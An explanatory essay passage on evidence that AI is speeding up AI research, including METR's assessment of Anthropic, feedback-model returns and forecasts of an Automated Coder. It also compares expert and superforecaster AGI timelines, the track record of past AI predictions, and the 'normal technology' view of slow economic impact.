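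AI companies' own figures are much higher. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures lines of code and not their quality. In informal polls in October, staff using the best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR called these polls very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

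The strongest evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's researchers had 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate is that the pace has doubled, but the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace.

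METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace of research rose from 1 to 1.9, AI supplied about 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. Without AI, the pace would have been about 1.18, so AI would have made research about 1.6 times as fast. Individuals could still have seen much larger gains. For example, if AI made 41% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would also go about 1.6 times as fast.

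The estimate warrants caution because the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and because growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

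Outsiders can't easily settle the question, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the details "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster" (Boston 25 News, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is also much harder to see in released models alone.

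A narrower experiment gave a less impressive result. METR asked six models to speed up the training of a small language model, which volunteers had already cut from 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people spent about $2,500 for each further 1% improvement. With up to $10,000 per run, GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while two older models gained nothing. The test was hard because the volunteers had already found the easy improvements. The models also worked alone, whereas Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant.

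None of these studies measures *r*, the returns to research in the feedback model. Forethought's paper on the size of a software explosion used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. At 1.2, each doubling of AI software takes 0.89 times as long as the last, so progress speeds up. At 0.4, each takes 2.8 times as long, and progress soon becomes very slow. The Anthropic result doesn't show which case is right, because handing more and more work to AI can raise the pace for a while even if *r* is below 1.

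The AI Futures Project uses speedups to forecast an Automated Coder, an AI so good that a leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Its simplest model assumes that the speedup minus one doubles at a steady rate. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, estimated a speedup of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and a speedup of 20 when the Automated Coder arrives. That takes

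5 × log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

which leads to the spring of 2028. If the speedup was really 1.2 in August, the same calculation gives 33 months and the spring of 2029. The date depends heavily on a quantity that companies and outside researchers measure very differently.

OpenAI has set a similar date for a more ambitious goal. It wants an automated researcher that can make progress on deep learning and alignment by March 2028, and says it is "making strong progress". This is a company's target, so it is better evidence of OpenAI's aims than of what will happen.

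### What experts expect, and what they were asked

In early 2025, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked 475 people, most of them researchers, whether scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. About 76% called it unlikely or very unlikely. The question covered only current approaches, so someone could answer "unlikely" and still expect AGI soon from a new method. Critics nevertheless often cite the result as evidence that AGI is far away. Reasoning models were only a few months old at the time, and it isn't clear whether respondents counted them as a current approach.

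In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record at predicting world events) when AGI would arrive. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

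Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which both groups considered 80% likely. On that assumption, the median expert gave a 25% chance of arrival by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 to remove the assumption lowers the chance by 2050 to 40%, so the experts' estimates make AGI more likely than not by around 2057. Strictly, the panel was also predicting when most of its members would agree that AGI exists, which might take a long time, judging by the argument over GPT-6 Astra.

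| Who answered | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2026 | AI succeeds at 80% of eight-hour software tasks on METR's test | 2028 |
| Experts, 2026 | The same | 2030 |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | AI outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Experts, 2026 | The same | 2050 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
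| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can fully automate every occupation | 2116 |

The last two rows come from a survey, led by Katja Grace, of 2,778 AI researchers. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the date given for occupations was 69 years later than the date for tasks, so the two answers can't both be good forecasts. Perhaps "occupation" makes people think of everything a nurse or a lawyer does, while "task" suggests something small and well defined.

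In Anthropic's surveys, published in October 2026 as *The AI expectations gap*, 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. Anthropic's staff see unreleased models, but they also chose to work at a company that expects rapid progress, so their confidence isn't independent evidence. This milestone is also far easier to reach than AGI as the panel defines it. One system could make a great discovery and still be worse than an ordinary accountant at accountancy, so someone could expect the discovery by 2030 and AGI by 2050 without contradiction.

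### How the forecasts turned out

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of forecasts in October. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had underestimated it less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Developments that the leaders predicted within six months tended to happen in six to 18 months.

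He included his own mistakes. In March 2025, he had argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, which many readers dismissed as hype. He also estimated that, if the trend continued, models would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026. The best score was already 40.7% at the end of 2025, a year early, and it reached 94% by the following September.

Forecasts over shorter periods have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median forecasts from a survey with the results for 2025. The forecast of 40% on FrontierMath was almost exactly right. On the computer-use test OSWorld, forecasters expected 60% and the result was 72.6%. Their largest error was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where they underestimated the result by 20 percentage points.

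Events have overtaken the forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel more quickly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the panel's first report, put the median expert's forecast at a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. AI did so in 2026. A single event can't refute a 60% forecast, but experts who expected it in 2026 would have given a much higher chance for 2040. In the spring of 2026, the median expert predicted that the best 80% time horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before that survey closed, METR had already published an 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

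The acceleration at Anthropic surprised even people who follow the field closely. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

Forecasts have also been too optimistic, and those errors are older and often larger. The researchers who coined the term "artificial intelligence" told the prospective funder of their 1956 conference that ten people could make "a significant advance" in two months on problems including language and self-improvement, as Obsolete's *In Defense of "Artificial Intelligence"* recounts. Herbert Simon's twenty-year forecast of 1965 failed just as badly.

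The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, also overestimated the speed of progress, but by much less. It describes AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent within a few years. The group graded the scenario in August 2026 and found that progress had run at about 70% to 90% of the predicted speed. The scenario did worse on politics, where it had China merging its AI projects by mid-2026, and the group saw no sign of that. The group was grading its own work, but many of the predictions were numerical, which limits how generous it could be.

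Large groups sometimes make good long-range forecasts. In 2016, 352 AI researchers predicted when machines would reach 32 milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged several years later that their answers were "just right" overall. Individuals, however, tend to be far too sure of themselves. Carlini (2025), a machine learning researcher, asked readers of his website to answer forecasting questions with ranges that they were 90% confident would contain the answer. On one question, the ranges were so narrow and so different that at most half could be right. Readers who expected little from AI were overconfident as often as those who expected AGI soon.

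Todd's results don't justify moving every forecast earlier. They cover 18 months of unusually fast progress. Many of the predictions were about the same trend, so their errors aren't independent. Much of the evidence also comes from benchmarks, where AI has improved most.

### Ability and impact

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, predicted in 2016 that the radiology profession would disappear within five years. He was wrong, and Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) reports his explanation that cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans, and that he had based his idea of the job on a former student who only read scans and never talked to anyone. Hinton was much more accurate about the technology, since AI systems can now read many kinds of scan. His main error was to treat one task as the whole job, and people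 risk the same error when they infer from a benchmark that office work will end.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor built a general view on this distinction in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that new methods have to become reliable products, and that people and organisations then have to change how they work, which takes decades even if the methods improve quickly. Economic history gives them some support. Overcoming Bias' *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* points out that steam, electricity and personal computers all took decades to have wide effects, because businesses had to reorganise around them. (GPT here stands for "general purpose technology".)

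Richard Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, argues that by November 2026 predictions of rapid improvement had clearly come true, but predictions of a rapid transformation of the world had not. He asks where the growth and the job losses are. This is a fair challenge to optimists, who have repeatedly assumed that a capable machine would change the economy almost at once. Many sceptics wrongly took the slow effects, or a model's latest silly error, as evidence that the technology itself would stop improving.

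Spending on AI fits the "normal technology" view less well. By Todd's count, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. This revenue shows that customers are adopting AI faster than the forecasters expected, though it doesn't measure productivity.

Adoption is fastest inside the AI companies. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, 62% more than in September, and the top 10% by usage each used at least $23,000 a day. These companies can use AI to improve AI without waiting for hospitals or law firms to reorganise. Slow effects on the wider economy are therefore a good reason to doubt forecasts of sudden mass unemployment, but a much weaker reason to doubt that AI research could speed up.
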